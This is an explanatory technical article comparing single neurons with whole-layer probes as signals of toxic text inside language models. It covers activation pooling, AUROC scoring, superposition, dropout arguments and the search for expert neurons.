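# Whole-layer representations and single neurons as signals of toxic content in language models

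## What it means to read toxicity from inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Along the way, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text, including whether it is toxic. Here, text counts as toxic if some dataset or classifier labels it rude, hateful, threatening or abusive. Definitions vary, but *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) uses a common one, text that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and divides toxicity into six attributes: general toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity, threat and sexually explicit language.

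Suppose a language model processes a comment from a website, and its operators want to tell from its activations whether the comment is toxic. They could monitor a single unit that tends to take high values on abusive text, or combine many units from one layer or several. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, but they use "neuron", "layer" and "aggregation" to mean quite different things, so their results are hard to compare until those terms are defined.

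### From a sentence to activations

A language model given the comment "Your idea is stupid." first splits it into tokens, or pieces of text. Here there might be five: "Your", "idea", "is", "stupid" and the full stop. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports that this list typically has 4,096 entries in models built on Llama, Meta's family of open models.

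That vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The model passes it through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector at "stupid" can take in something from "Your" and "idea" and come to represent an insult to someone's idea, not just the word. In models that write from left to right, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Your" holds nothing about "stupid". The feed-forward block, also called the MLP block, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a large matrix to get a score for each vocabulary entry, and it uses these scores to determine the next token.

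Neurons sit in the feed-forward block. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the block as a sum with one term per neuron:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the token's residual-stream vector as it enters the block. Each neuron i has two fixed vectors learned in training, an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. The model multiplies kᵢ and x entry by entry, adds up the products, and applies a non-linear function σ. The result, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation, a single number that sets how much of vᵢ the block adds to the residual stream.

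As a toy example with three entries, let x at the token "stupid" be (0.5, −1, 1.1) and let a neuron's input vector be (1, 0, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2.7. If σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, the activation is also 2.7, and the neuron adds 2.7 times its output vector to the stream. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use a more elaborate version with a gate, but Yang and colleagues show that the sum keeps the same form.

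A neuron has a natural axis because σ acts on each neuron's number separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. After σ they hold 1 and 0. Rotating the pair of inputs by 45 degrees before applying σ gives about 1.41 and 0. σ leaves these unchanged, and rotating them back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Replacing the block's neurons with mixtures of them therefore changes what it computes.

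The residual stream has no such function acting on its individual entries. The blocks read it through products like kᵢ · x, which stay the same when x and kᵢ rotate together. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and have a model with essentially the same behaviour in which entry number 7 held something else. (Training can still give particular entries unusual roles, since common training algorithms adjust each weight separately.) The architecture therefore gives us a reason to ask what a single neuron responds to, and much less reason to ask this about a single residual-stream coordinate. Having a natural axis does not guarantee that a neuron tracks one concept that a person would recognise.

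Some studies use "neuron" differently. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, define neurons as the outputs of all linear layers outside the attention blocks, taken before any non-linearity. This appears to include the layer that writes back to the residual stream, whose outputs are coordinates of the stream and not neurons in the sense above. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, use "safety neurons" for units taken from either the feed-forward activations or the residual stream.

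### What gets combined

In one pass over a comment, a language model produces a number for each unit at each layer and token. A detector has to combine these numbers into one score per text. Most of what the literature calls aggregation or pooling is a choice about which dimension (layer, token or unit) to collapse, and how.

The first step is to combine each unit's values across tokens, because a five-token comment gives five values per unit and a fifty-token comment gives fifty. Suppose a neuron has the values 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 2.7 and 0.5 over the five tokens of "Your idea is stupid." Mean pooling gives 0.7, maximum pooling gives 2.7 and last-token pooling gives 0.5. If the sentence is part of a longer comment with 45 more tokens at 0.1 each, the mean falls to 0.16 while the maximum stays at 2.7. Mean pooling dilutes a short insult in a long text. Maximum pooling preserves it, but gives just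 as much weight to a stray high value on a harmless word. Last-token pooling depends on the attention blocks to carry the relevant information to the end of the text.

Studies reduce a sentence's token activations to one value by taking the maximum, the mean or the last token. Suau et al. take each neuron's maximum over the sentence and treat each neuron as a separate classifier. *SGM* (2025) applies the same rule to models that handle both images and text, taking the maximum over both kinds of token. Waldis et al., Yang et al. and Jiao et al. take the mean. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) average over tokens in one of their two methods and read the last token in the other. Researchers can also learn a weight for each token. When a study compares a neuron scored by its maximum with a layer scored by its mean, the difference in score may come from how the tokens were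 combined rather than from the number of units.

With the tokens collapsed, each text has one vector per layer: its layer representation. The usual way to get a score from it is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations while the model itself stays fixed. Yang and colleagues use the standard linear form:

P(toxic) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

In this formula, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and x is the token-averaged residual stream at the final layer. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the predictions fit the labels. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trains the same kind of probe on GPT-2 and describes its weight vector as an aggregate of all the relevant signals in the model. This overstates what a probe of one layer can capture, but the probe does combine every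 unit in that layer, each with its own weight and sign.

Applying a probe to a layer is very different from averaging the layer's units, which amounts to using a probe whose weights are all equal. If one unit rises by 1 on toxic text and another falls by 1, their average does not change, but the output of a probe with weights of 1 and −1 rises by 2. Although "pooling across a layer" sounds like averaging its units, the phrase rarely means that in the toxicity literature, and there would be little point in doing it.

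Shaik and colleagues use "aggregated layer-wise" features in a different sense. They sort the vectors of all texts at one layer into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It places two centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The researchers use the labels only afterwards, to check how well group membership matches toxicity. A probe finds the direction that best separates toxic from non-toxic text, while k-means finds the most prominent split in the data, which could as easily be topic or length. A poor clustering score is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks information about toxicity.

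The results of clustering also depend on what is clustered. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) clusters individual tokens instead of whole texts, and finds that the groups follow a token's role in the text much more than the topic of the comment. Most of the largest groups contain function words and other frequent words. Profanity and slurs do form their own groups, but these don't show how whole comments would cluster.

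Beniwal and Singh also average over the texts. They take the difference between each unit's average activation on toxic prompts and its average on neutral prompts, then add up the absolute differences across the layer. If a layer's three units differ by 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, the layer scores 0.8. They use this score to rank layers and choose where to intervene. It cannot classify an individual comment because it is computed from averages over sets of prompts. The score also grows with the general size of a layer's activations, so a high score does not by itself show that the layer separates toxic from neutral text more cleanly than other layers do. Their second statistic is the share of the total that comes from the tenth of units with the largest differences, which indicates how concentrated the difference is within the layer.

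Finally, a detector can draw on several layers. Jiao and colleagues build theirs, called SIREN, in steps:

1. They train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
2. In each layer they rank the units by the size of their weights and keep the smallest set that makes up a chosen share of the total.
3. They multiply the kept activations by a layer weight, which runs from 0 for the layer with the worst probe to 1 for the layer with the best.
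4. They join everything into one long vector and train a small neural network on it.

If the best layer's probe scored 0.80 and the worst 0.70, a layer at 0.75 would get a weight of 0.5, and the worst layer would contribute nothing even though its probe performed reasonably well. The units stay separate until the final network combines them, so no step averages across layers.

"Cross-layer" can also refer to directions instead of activations. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) extracts directions associated with toxicity from every layer and pools them into one shared subspace, because a direction found at layer 14 also shifts the model towards toxic words when added at layers 1 and 24. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) takes a similar approach, though in GPT-2 it finds several distinct toxic directions, some similar across layers and some not. Both papers remove the subspace from the model to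 reduce toxic output, and neither uses it as a detector.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers fit a probe on one set of labelled texts and test it on a separate set. The probe scores each text, and the most common measure of how good the scores are in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

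Here are six short texts with invented scores from a single neuron:

| Text | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Your idea is stupid. | toxic | 2.7 |
| What an idiot. | toxic | 1.4 |
| Nobody wants you here. | toxic | 0.6 |
| That was a stupid mistake of mine. | non-toxic | 1.9 |
| The meeting moved to noon. | non-toxic | 0.5 |
| Thanks for the fix. | non-toxic | 0.2 |

Three toxic and three non-toxic texts make nine pairs. The toxic text at 2.7 scores higher than all three non-toxic ones. The toxic texts at 1.4 and 0.6 each score higher than two non-toxic texts and lower than the one at 1.9. The toxic text therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. The neuron in this example responds largely to insulting words, so it ranks a piece of self-criticism above an insult that contains no such word.

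AUROC needs no threshold, but a working detector does. The F1 score measures performance at a given threshold, as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that get flagged). With a threshold of 1.0, the neuron flags three texts, two of which are toxic, and misses one toxic text, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. With a threshold of 0.55, the same neuron flags four texts, including all three toxic ones, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. Jiao and colleagues report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and safe classes. Yang and colleagues also report an "F1", but theirs measures how much generated text overlaps with reference sentences and does not measure detection.

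A method that outputs only yes or no can still have an AUROC, but the lost detail can lower it. If we recorded only whether the neuron above had passed 1.0, many pairs would become ties, and the AUROC would drop from 0.78 to 0.67. This matters for k-means when the only score it gives a text is the text's group.

Suau and colleagues prefer AUROC partly because random guessing scores 0.5 however few of the texts are toxic. Accuracy has no such fixed baseline. In the version of the Jigsaw dataset that Shaik and colleagues describe, 6,090 of 63,978 comments are toxic, so a detector that labels every comment harmless is right about 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues report accuracy above 91% for their probes on a different version of the data, but how good that result is depends on the share of toxic comments in their test set.

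Researchers also usually use AUROC to define an expert neuron, one whose activation alone separates toxic from non-toxic text better than chance. Suau and colleagues count any neuron with an AUROC above 0.5. This excludes a neuron at 0.2, which is still quite informative because its activation reliably drops on toxic text, so a probe could use it with a negative weight.

### Text read, text written and text to come

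The term "toxicity detection" can refer to three different targets, which are easy to confuse but which Waldis and colleagues distinguish. The simplest is the toxicity of the text the model reads, which they predict from the model's activations over that text. Predicting the toxicity of the comment "Your idea is stupid." is an example, as are most experiments on labelled comments.

Another target is toxicity in the model's own output. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the model receives a toxic prompt and writes up to 64 tokens. The researchers average its activations over those tokens, excluding the prompt, and take the label from a separate toxicity classifier. In live use, a detector may have to classify text before it is finished. For that case, Jiao and colleagues average the activations over the tokens up to the current one and update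 the score as the text grows.

The hardest task is predicting the toxicity of text the model has not yet written. Waldis and colleagues let each model continue a prompt 25 times, score every continuation with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and keep the highest score. They then try to predict that score from the model's activations over the prompt alone. Since a model can continue the same prompt in many ways, the prediction is about a range of possible texts rather than any single one. Shaik and colleagues look at individual tokens, comparing the model's final hidden state just before it produces a toxic token with the state before a harmless one.

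Success on one target does not carry over to another. If a model answers an abusive comment politely, a detector for toxic input should flag the comment, but a detector for toxic output should not flag the reply. The targets are also hard to separate because, as Waldis and colleagues find, models tend to reproduce the toxicity of their prompts. A probe that seems to predict toxic output may therefore only be detecting a toxic prompt. Telling the two apart would require comparing equally toxic prompts whose continuations differ in toxicity.

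### The main datasets

Jigsaw, named after the Google unit that released it, consists of online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not. The 2018 version contains comments from Wikipedia, with subcategories such as insults, obscenity and identity hate. Results reported on Jigsaw may rest on different texts, because studies use collections of very different sizes. Yang and colleagues use 561,808 comments and Shaik and colleagues use 63,978, while Suau and colleagues identify their expert neurons using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences.

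ToxiCN is a dataset of Chinese social media posts built for research on offensive language and hate speech. Shaik and colleagues give its size as 12,011 posts, 6,461 of them toxic, which makes it far more balanced than Jigsaw. Their appendix lists only 1,274 toxic and 1,137 non-toxic samples, about a fifth of that total.

RealToxicityPrompts, by contrast, mainly tests what models write. It contains some 99,000 opening passages for a model to continue, and a classifier scores the continuations. Yang and colleagues use its "challenge" subset, 1,199 prompts chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text. The labels in all three datasets have faults, whether they come from annotators or from a classifier.

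The safety datasets used for SIREN label harmful content, a broader category than toxicity that includes politely worded requests for dangerous instructions. A detector can do well on these datasets and still miss ordinary insults, or catch insults and do poorly on the datasets.

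## Why many weak units can outperform one

A unit that is only slightly more active on toxic text makes a poor detector, but adding together a hundred such units can make a good one. The units' errors partly cancel, just as averaging a hundred rough measurements of a table gives a better estimate of its length than a single measurement. The improvement can be anything from very large to almost nothing, depending on how closely the units' errors are related.

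### Adding up weak signals

Take a unit whose values on toxic texts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and whose values on non-toxic texts follow another with the same spread but a lower mean. The standard measure of how far apart the two groups lie is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = (mean on toxic texts − mean on non-toxic texts) / standard deviation

AUROC follows directly from d′. If we pick one toxic and one non-toxic text at random and subtract the second score from the first, the result is also normally distributed. Its mean is d′ standard deviations, and its spread is √2 times that of a single score, because both scores vary. AUROC is the probability that the result is positive:

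AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A unit with an AUROC of 0.55 has a d′ of about 0.18, so its two distributions overlap almost completely.

Now add up n units that all have the same d′, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The gap between the two class means becomes n times as large. If the units are independent, the standard deviation becomes only √n times as large, since a unit that reads too high on some text is often offset by one that reads too low. If the units correlate positively, the standard deviation grows faster. In general:

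d′ of the sum = d′ · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The table gives the AUROC of the sum when each unit alone has an AUROC of 0.55. With 100 independent units, the square root is 10, so d′ rises to about 1.8 and AUROC to about 0.90. With 100 units and ρ = 0.1, the square root is only about 3, and AUROC reaches about 0.65. These figures illustrate the formula and do not come from any model.

| Number of units | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
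|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

As n grows, the square root approaches √(1/ρ), so with ρ = 0.1, no number of units can do better than ten independent ones. If every unit's activation also rises slightly on long comments, for example, adding more units does not remove the error this causes.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between units within each class, measured separately for toxic and non-toxic texts. Two units that both have higher activations on toxic text will correlate across a mixed dataset for that reason alone, but this correlation doesn't reduce the benefit of combining them.

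Real units also vary in how well they detect toxic text. In Qwen-2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, Beniwal and Singh found that the differences between toxic and neutral text were concentrated in relatively few units, with strong signals in the first few MLP layers. They found other patterns in other models. Combining units helps less when a few of them carry most of the signal. For example, if one unit has an AUROC of 0.76 and 99 others have 0.53, all independent, an equal-weight sum reaches 0.78, barely better than the best unit alone. A sum with the best possible weights reaches 0.84.

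### Choosing the weights

Because rising and falling units cancel in a plain average, its AUROC can stay at 0.5 however many units go into it. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear weights are:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Δμ lists the difference between the class means for each unit. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies within a class and how each pair varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the units are uncorrelated, each weight is the unit's mean difference divided by its variance, so it has the same sign as that difference. For correlated units, the inverse also corrects for errors they share.

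That correction can matter more than the signs. Suppose 50 units rise with toxicity and have an AUROC of 0.55 each, 50 fall and have an AUROC of 0.45 each, and every pair correlates at 0.1. Subtracting the falling units from the rising ones also subtracts the error they share, which brings the AUROC to about 0.91, slightly higher than if the units were independent. When all the units moved in the same direction, the same correlation limited the sum's AUROC to 0.65.

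A unit that carries no information about toxicity on its own can also improve a detector. Suppose unit A has an AUROC of 0.64, unit B has an AUROC of 0.5, and their values correlate at 0.8 within each class. The best weights are 1 for A and −0.8 for B, which give a combined AUROC of 0.72. For example, A might respond to both insults and comment length, and B only to length. Subtracting B would then remove some of the effect of length and make the response to insults clearer. Suau and colleagues rate each neuron in isolation, so they would have no reason to keep B.

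Plain averages are still useful when the units are selected beforehand. *SEDATE* (2026) tracks aggression as a model generates text by averaging the activations of a set of feed-forward neurons, with negative values counted as zero. The set contains only neurons that activate more on aggressive text, so their signals do not cancel out. However, the average cannot remove errors that the neurons share.

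### From training data to new data

A probe over a whole layer can put all its weight on one neuron and none on the rest. The best probe therefore cannot do worse on its training data than the best neuron in that layer, provided that both use the same token pooling and that training optimizes the weights for the measure being compared. This is a common argument for using whole layers, but it gives little reason to think the other units help, because it would hold even if they were all pure noise.

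Shaik and colleagues use k-means, which ignores the labels, so a clustered layer can score below its best single neuron even on the data used to fit the clusters.

The practical value of a whole-layer probe depends on how large the gain is and how much of it remains on texts the probe has not seen. A probe on a layer with 4,096 units has 4,096 weights to set, while Suau and colleagues identify their neurons with 2,500 sentences. A probe with more weights than sentences can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect training score would not be evidence that the probe detects toxicity.

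For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 independent units, of which 100 each have an AUROC of 0.55 and the rest carry no information. With the best possible weights, the combined AUROC is 0.90. If we instead estimate the weights from 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic texts, weighting each unit by the observed difference between its class means, the expected AUROC on new texts is about 0.73. It is lower because the 3,996 uninformative units get small weights by chance, which together add a lot of noise. With ten times as many training texts, the expected AUROC rises to about 0.86. If we knew in advance which 100 units were informative, the original 2,500 texts would be enough for about 0.89.

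A single neuron can also outperform a probe trained on the whole layer. If only one of the layer's 4,096 neurons carries any signal, with an AUROC of 0.76, the same procedure gives a probe that scores about 0.58 on new texts, while the neuron alone would still score 0.76. Developers can limit this loss by penalizing large weights or dropping most units, as Jiao and colleagues do in SIREN, but how well this works depends on the data.

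Picking the best single neuron out of many can overstate how well it detects toxicity, because some neurons score well by chance. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic texts, the measured AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.014. If 4,096 such neurons were independent, the best would reach about 0.55 by chance. About half would pass 0.5, the threshold that Suau and colleagues use for an expert neuron. A fair comparison therefore requires selecting the neuron and fitting the probe on one set of texts, then scoring both on another.

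### Why the signal may lie across many units

The formulas show what a detector gains if many units carry information about toxicity, but not why many units would. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, although a model could in principle have one neuron for insults and another for threats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

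The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of an insult. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in small networks that had to pass five artificial features through two numbers. When the features were usually all present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

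Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference is tolerable if features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of units could hold many more features than units, with each feature represented by a pattern over many neurons. This resembles what neuroscientists call a population code, in which the activity of a group of cells carries the information.

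Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. The interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that a network's random starting weights alone can produce polysemantic neurons, even when the network has more neurons than features.

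A detector that reads one polysemantic neuron can mistake an unrelated feature for toxicity, but combining neurons can separate the two. Suppose one neuron's activation is "insult plus sport" and another's is "insult minus sport", where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A polite football report and an insult unrelated to sport both score 1 on the first neuron. Adding the two activations cancels sport and leaves twice the insult value. If a third feature, such as cookery, raised both neurons as much as an insult does, no weighting of these two could distinguish it from an insult, but adding a third neuron might.

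In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) derive bounds on how many neurons are needed to represent a given number of features. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover those values. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active in any one text. If any algorithm can be used to recover the values, about k·log(m/k) neurons are enough. If a linear probe has to recover them, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and k²·log m is enough.

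Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of active features doubles the neurons needed in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second. Passing the probe's output through a non-linear function hardly helps. The total number of features matters much less, since it enters the bounds only through its logarithm. These bounds are for recovering every feature from every possible combination, and a toxicity probe has to do much less. But they suggest a difficulty with long comments, because averaging over tokens combines the features of many words into one vector, which increases the number of active features.

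Garg and colleagues also show that a probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the model stores the feature. In one of their examples, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, but a probe can still read "cat" perfectly if its own direction is perpendicular to "happy". A large weight on a neuron in a toxicity probe may therefore mean that the neuron responds to toxicity, or only that it helps cancel something else, as unit B did above.

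Theory does not settle whether toxicity is in superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. In the toy models covered by the 2024 survey, features that matter more for the training objective get their own dimensions. The survey also cites experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to high-level features. Abusive language is not rare on the web, but most text can be predicted without knowing much about abuse, so one could argue for either outcome.

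### Whether toxicity is a direction

A linear probe also depends on toxicity corresponding, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. This is a specific case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features as directions. Elhage and colleagues see a reason to expect this in the networks' architecture, because most of the computation is multiplying and adding, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if that feature is a direction.

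The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists several counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, and other models place numbers along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong version of the claim almost certainly false for language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) had already questioned the assumption that each feature has a single direction.

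Lee and colleagues object that no experiment can refute the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one place in the model, one feature and one dataset at a time, with a specified tolerance for error.

A probe's accuracy depends on how the feature it looks for is defined. Researchers trained linear probes on a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. The probes were right 62–75% of the time when classifying pieces as black or white, but reached 99% accuracy at one layer when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had the information but did not organise it by colour. Similarly, a toxicity probe might score poorly because the layer lacks the information, or because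 the dataset's definition of toxicity does not match the distinctions the model makes.

The evidence on toxicity itself is fairly encouraging. Lee and colleagues count detoxification among the supporting cases in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, OPT and Llama 3 8B, with the strongest effects in the middle layers. This fits somewhat poorly with the theory, because the mathematical arguments that features should be linear apply only to a model's last layer. Detoxification also involves changing what a model writes, so success at it does not establish how accurately a probe detects toxicity in a comment.

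A detector can work even if the full hypothesis does not hold, as long as toxic and non-toxic texts fall mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary. If insults and threats had different directions, a probe could still add the two together. It would fail if, for example, toxic texts took middling values along some direction while non-toxic texts took both high and low ones. Researchers can check for this by training a non-linear classifier on the same activations. Lee and colleagues note that researchers who never try one cannot rule out that it would have done better.

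### Dropout, randomness and other arguments against neurons

Shaik and colleagues also make several arguments for layers based on the nature of neurons rather than on statistics. One is that a neuron outputs a single number, which is too little to hold a rich concept. But a probe also outputs a single number. It computes that number as a weighted sum plus a constant, just as a neuron computes its input to σ, so a neuron in the next layer could in principle have exactly the probe's weights. They also argue that individual neurons were not trained to act as classifiers, but this is equally true of whole layers.

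Another argument concerns dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Shaik and colleagues reason that a network trained in this way cannot rely on any single neuron, so no neuron can be guaranteed to encode a given meaning consistently. This may not even apply to most of their models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, write that developers generally do not use dropout for large language models. BERT and GPT-2 had a dropout rate of 10%, but the developers of the original LLaMA reported none. Liu and colleagues do not give rates for BART, Mistral, GLM-4, Falcon or MPT, which Shaik and colleagues also use. If dropout were the main problem, one would expect BERT's neurons to be clearly worse than Llama's, but the two score almost the same in Shaik and colleagues' own comparison. (The models differ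 in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.)

Even where developers did use dropout, it could have made single neurons either more or less useful by themselves. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced dropout, switched off each hidden unit half the time so that no unit could depend on particular others being present. That should make each unit more useful by itself. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014) similarly says that dropout encourages features to stay helpful when others disappear.

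The argument for using whole layers also starts from dropout. According to *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026), dropout sometimes switches off a neuron that detects vertical lines, so other neurons have to learn to detect them too, and none remains indispensable. But a dispensable neuron can still be informative. If ten neurons detect insults equally well, a detector can do without any one of them, but it can also work with only one.

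Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that such copies exist. They trained small BERT models with and without dropout, then tried to change facts the models had learned. One editing method worked better on the models without dropout, and another worked equally well on both. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to change. Whether copies would help a toxicity detector depends on ρ, because they add much to one another only when they make different mistakes.

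Shaik and colleagues also describe neuron activations as "stochastic", or random. Dropout cannot cause this in a finished model because it operates only during training, and *Continuous Dropout* (2019) explains that predictions at the test stage use the entire network. With the weights fixed, the same text produces the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A model usually samples each token at random when it writes, but this changes the text and not the activations that a given text produces.

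A neuron's response varies with the context. The neuron in the earlier AUROC example also responded to self-criticism, and a polysemantic neuron may respond to something unrelated. The standard deviation in d′ measures this variation from text to text. Running the model on the same comment a hundred times would not reduce it, but combining units that make errors on different comments would. Shaik and colleagues support their claim by showing that few neurons remain as the AUROC threshold rises. This is evidence that most neurons are weak detectors, which is a good reason to combine them, but it is not evidence that they behave randomly.

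### What speaks for single units

Once someone has chosen a neuron, a detector based on it has to estimate only a direction (whether high values mean toxic or non-toxic) and a threshold. A few hundred labelled texts can fix both quite precisely, whereas a probe over a layer may need many thousands to set its weights well. A single neuron is therefore most attractive when labelled data is scarce and the signal is concentrated.

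A neuron is also easier to inspect than a whole-layer probe. A researcher can sort a large collection of comments by the neuron's activation and read the highest ones to see whether they are insults or just mention a disliked group. If the detector flags a harmless comment, the researcher can find the token that activated the neuron. A probe's score is a sum of thousands of terms, many of which may only cancel others, so reading the largest weights can give the wrong idea of what the probe detects.

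This advantage depends on finding a neuron with a reasonably clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons correspond cleanly to features, but that this seems rare in large language models. Looking only at a neuron's highest activations can also make its meaning seem clearer than it is, because the neuron may respond most strongly to insults and more weakly to several unrelated things.

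Some researchers therefore look for units that are easier to interpret than neurons. Dictionary-learning methods break a layer's activations down into a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of these features come substantially closer than neurons to having a single meaning. A detector could monitor just one feature and still draw on many units in the layer, because the feature's value is a weighted combination of them.

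## Single neurons and whole layers compared directly

To compare a neuron with a layer, researchers must first choose the neuron. A large language model can have more than a million candidates, most of which carry little information about toxicity. Suau and colleagues choose theirs with a search procedure that grew out of research on sentiment. Shaik and colleagues then used the same procedure to choose the neurons they compared with whole layers.

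### How researchers find expert neurons

The search for such neurons goes back to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found "sentiment neurons" in an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time. Changing the values of these neurons made the network's output more positive or more negative. In 2022, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff extended the idea to any concept that a set of example sentences can define. Their method treats every neuron in a model as a possible classifier:

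1. Collect sentences that contain the concept and sentences that do not.
2. Run the model on each sentence and record each neuron's highest value over the tokens, before the non-linear function.
3. Use that value as the neuron's score for the sentence, and measure how well the scores separate the two groups.
4. Rank the neurons by this measure and keep the best ones as experts.

The 2022 version measured separation with average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. The baseline for average precision depends on the data, since random scores get about 0.2 if a fifth of the sentences contain the concept and 0.5 if half do. Suau and colleagues switched to AUROC, which avoids this problem. When they ranked the neurons of MPT-7B by each measure and switched off the top ones, the results were similar.

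For toxicity, the search used 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw. The listed layer sizes imply that it covered 384,000 units in GPT2-XL, about 1.05 million in Mistral-7B and about 2.46 million in Falcon-40B.

### How well the best neurons do

Suau and colleagues do not list the AUROC of their best neurons, but we can work it out from another number. Their method for reducing toxic output, AURA, multiplies the output of each expert neuron by a damping factor α, which Suau and colleagues calculate from the neuron's AUROC:

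α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROC)

A neuron that performs at chance has an α of 1 and is left unchanged, while a perfect detector has an α of 0 and outputs zero. Rearranging the formula gives AUROC = 1 − α/2. A later section covers how the damping affects the model's writing.

The lowest α in each model is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so each model's best neuron has an AUROC of roughly 0.85 to 0.90. The best neuron is weakest in GPT2-XL, the smallest of the eight models, at about 0.85, and strongest in Mistral-7B, at about 0.90. The best neurons of MPT-7B, MPT-30B, Llama 2, Falcon-7B, its instruction-tuned version and Falcon-40B fall in between. The two largest models, MPT-30B and Falcon-40B, have the most neurons above 0.5, but their best neurons are not the strongest.

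Luck alone cannot explain scores this high. If a million independent neurons were unrelated to toxicity, the best of them would reach an AUROC of only about 0.57 on 2,500 sentences. Luck could still have inflated the scores a little, because Suau and colleagues measured them on the same sentences they used to find the neurons. At an AUROC of 0.87, the sampling error is about 0.01, and choosing the top neuron probably inflates its score by about 0.01 to 0.03.

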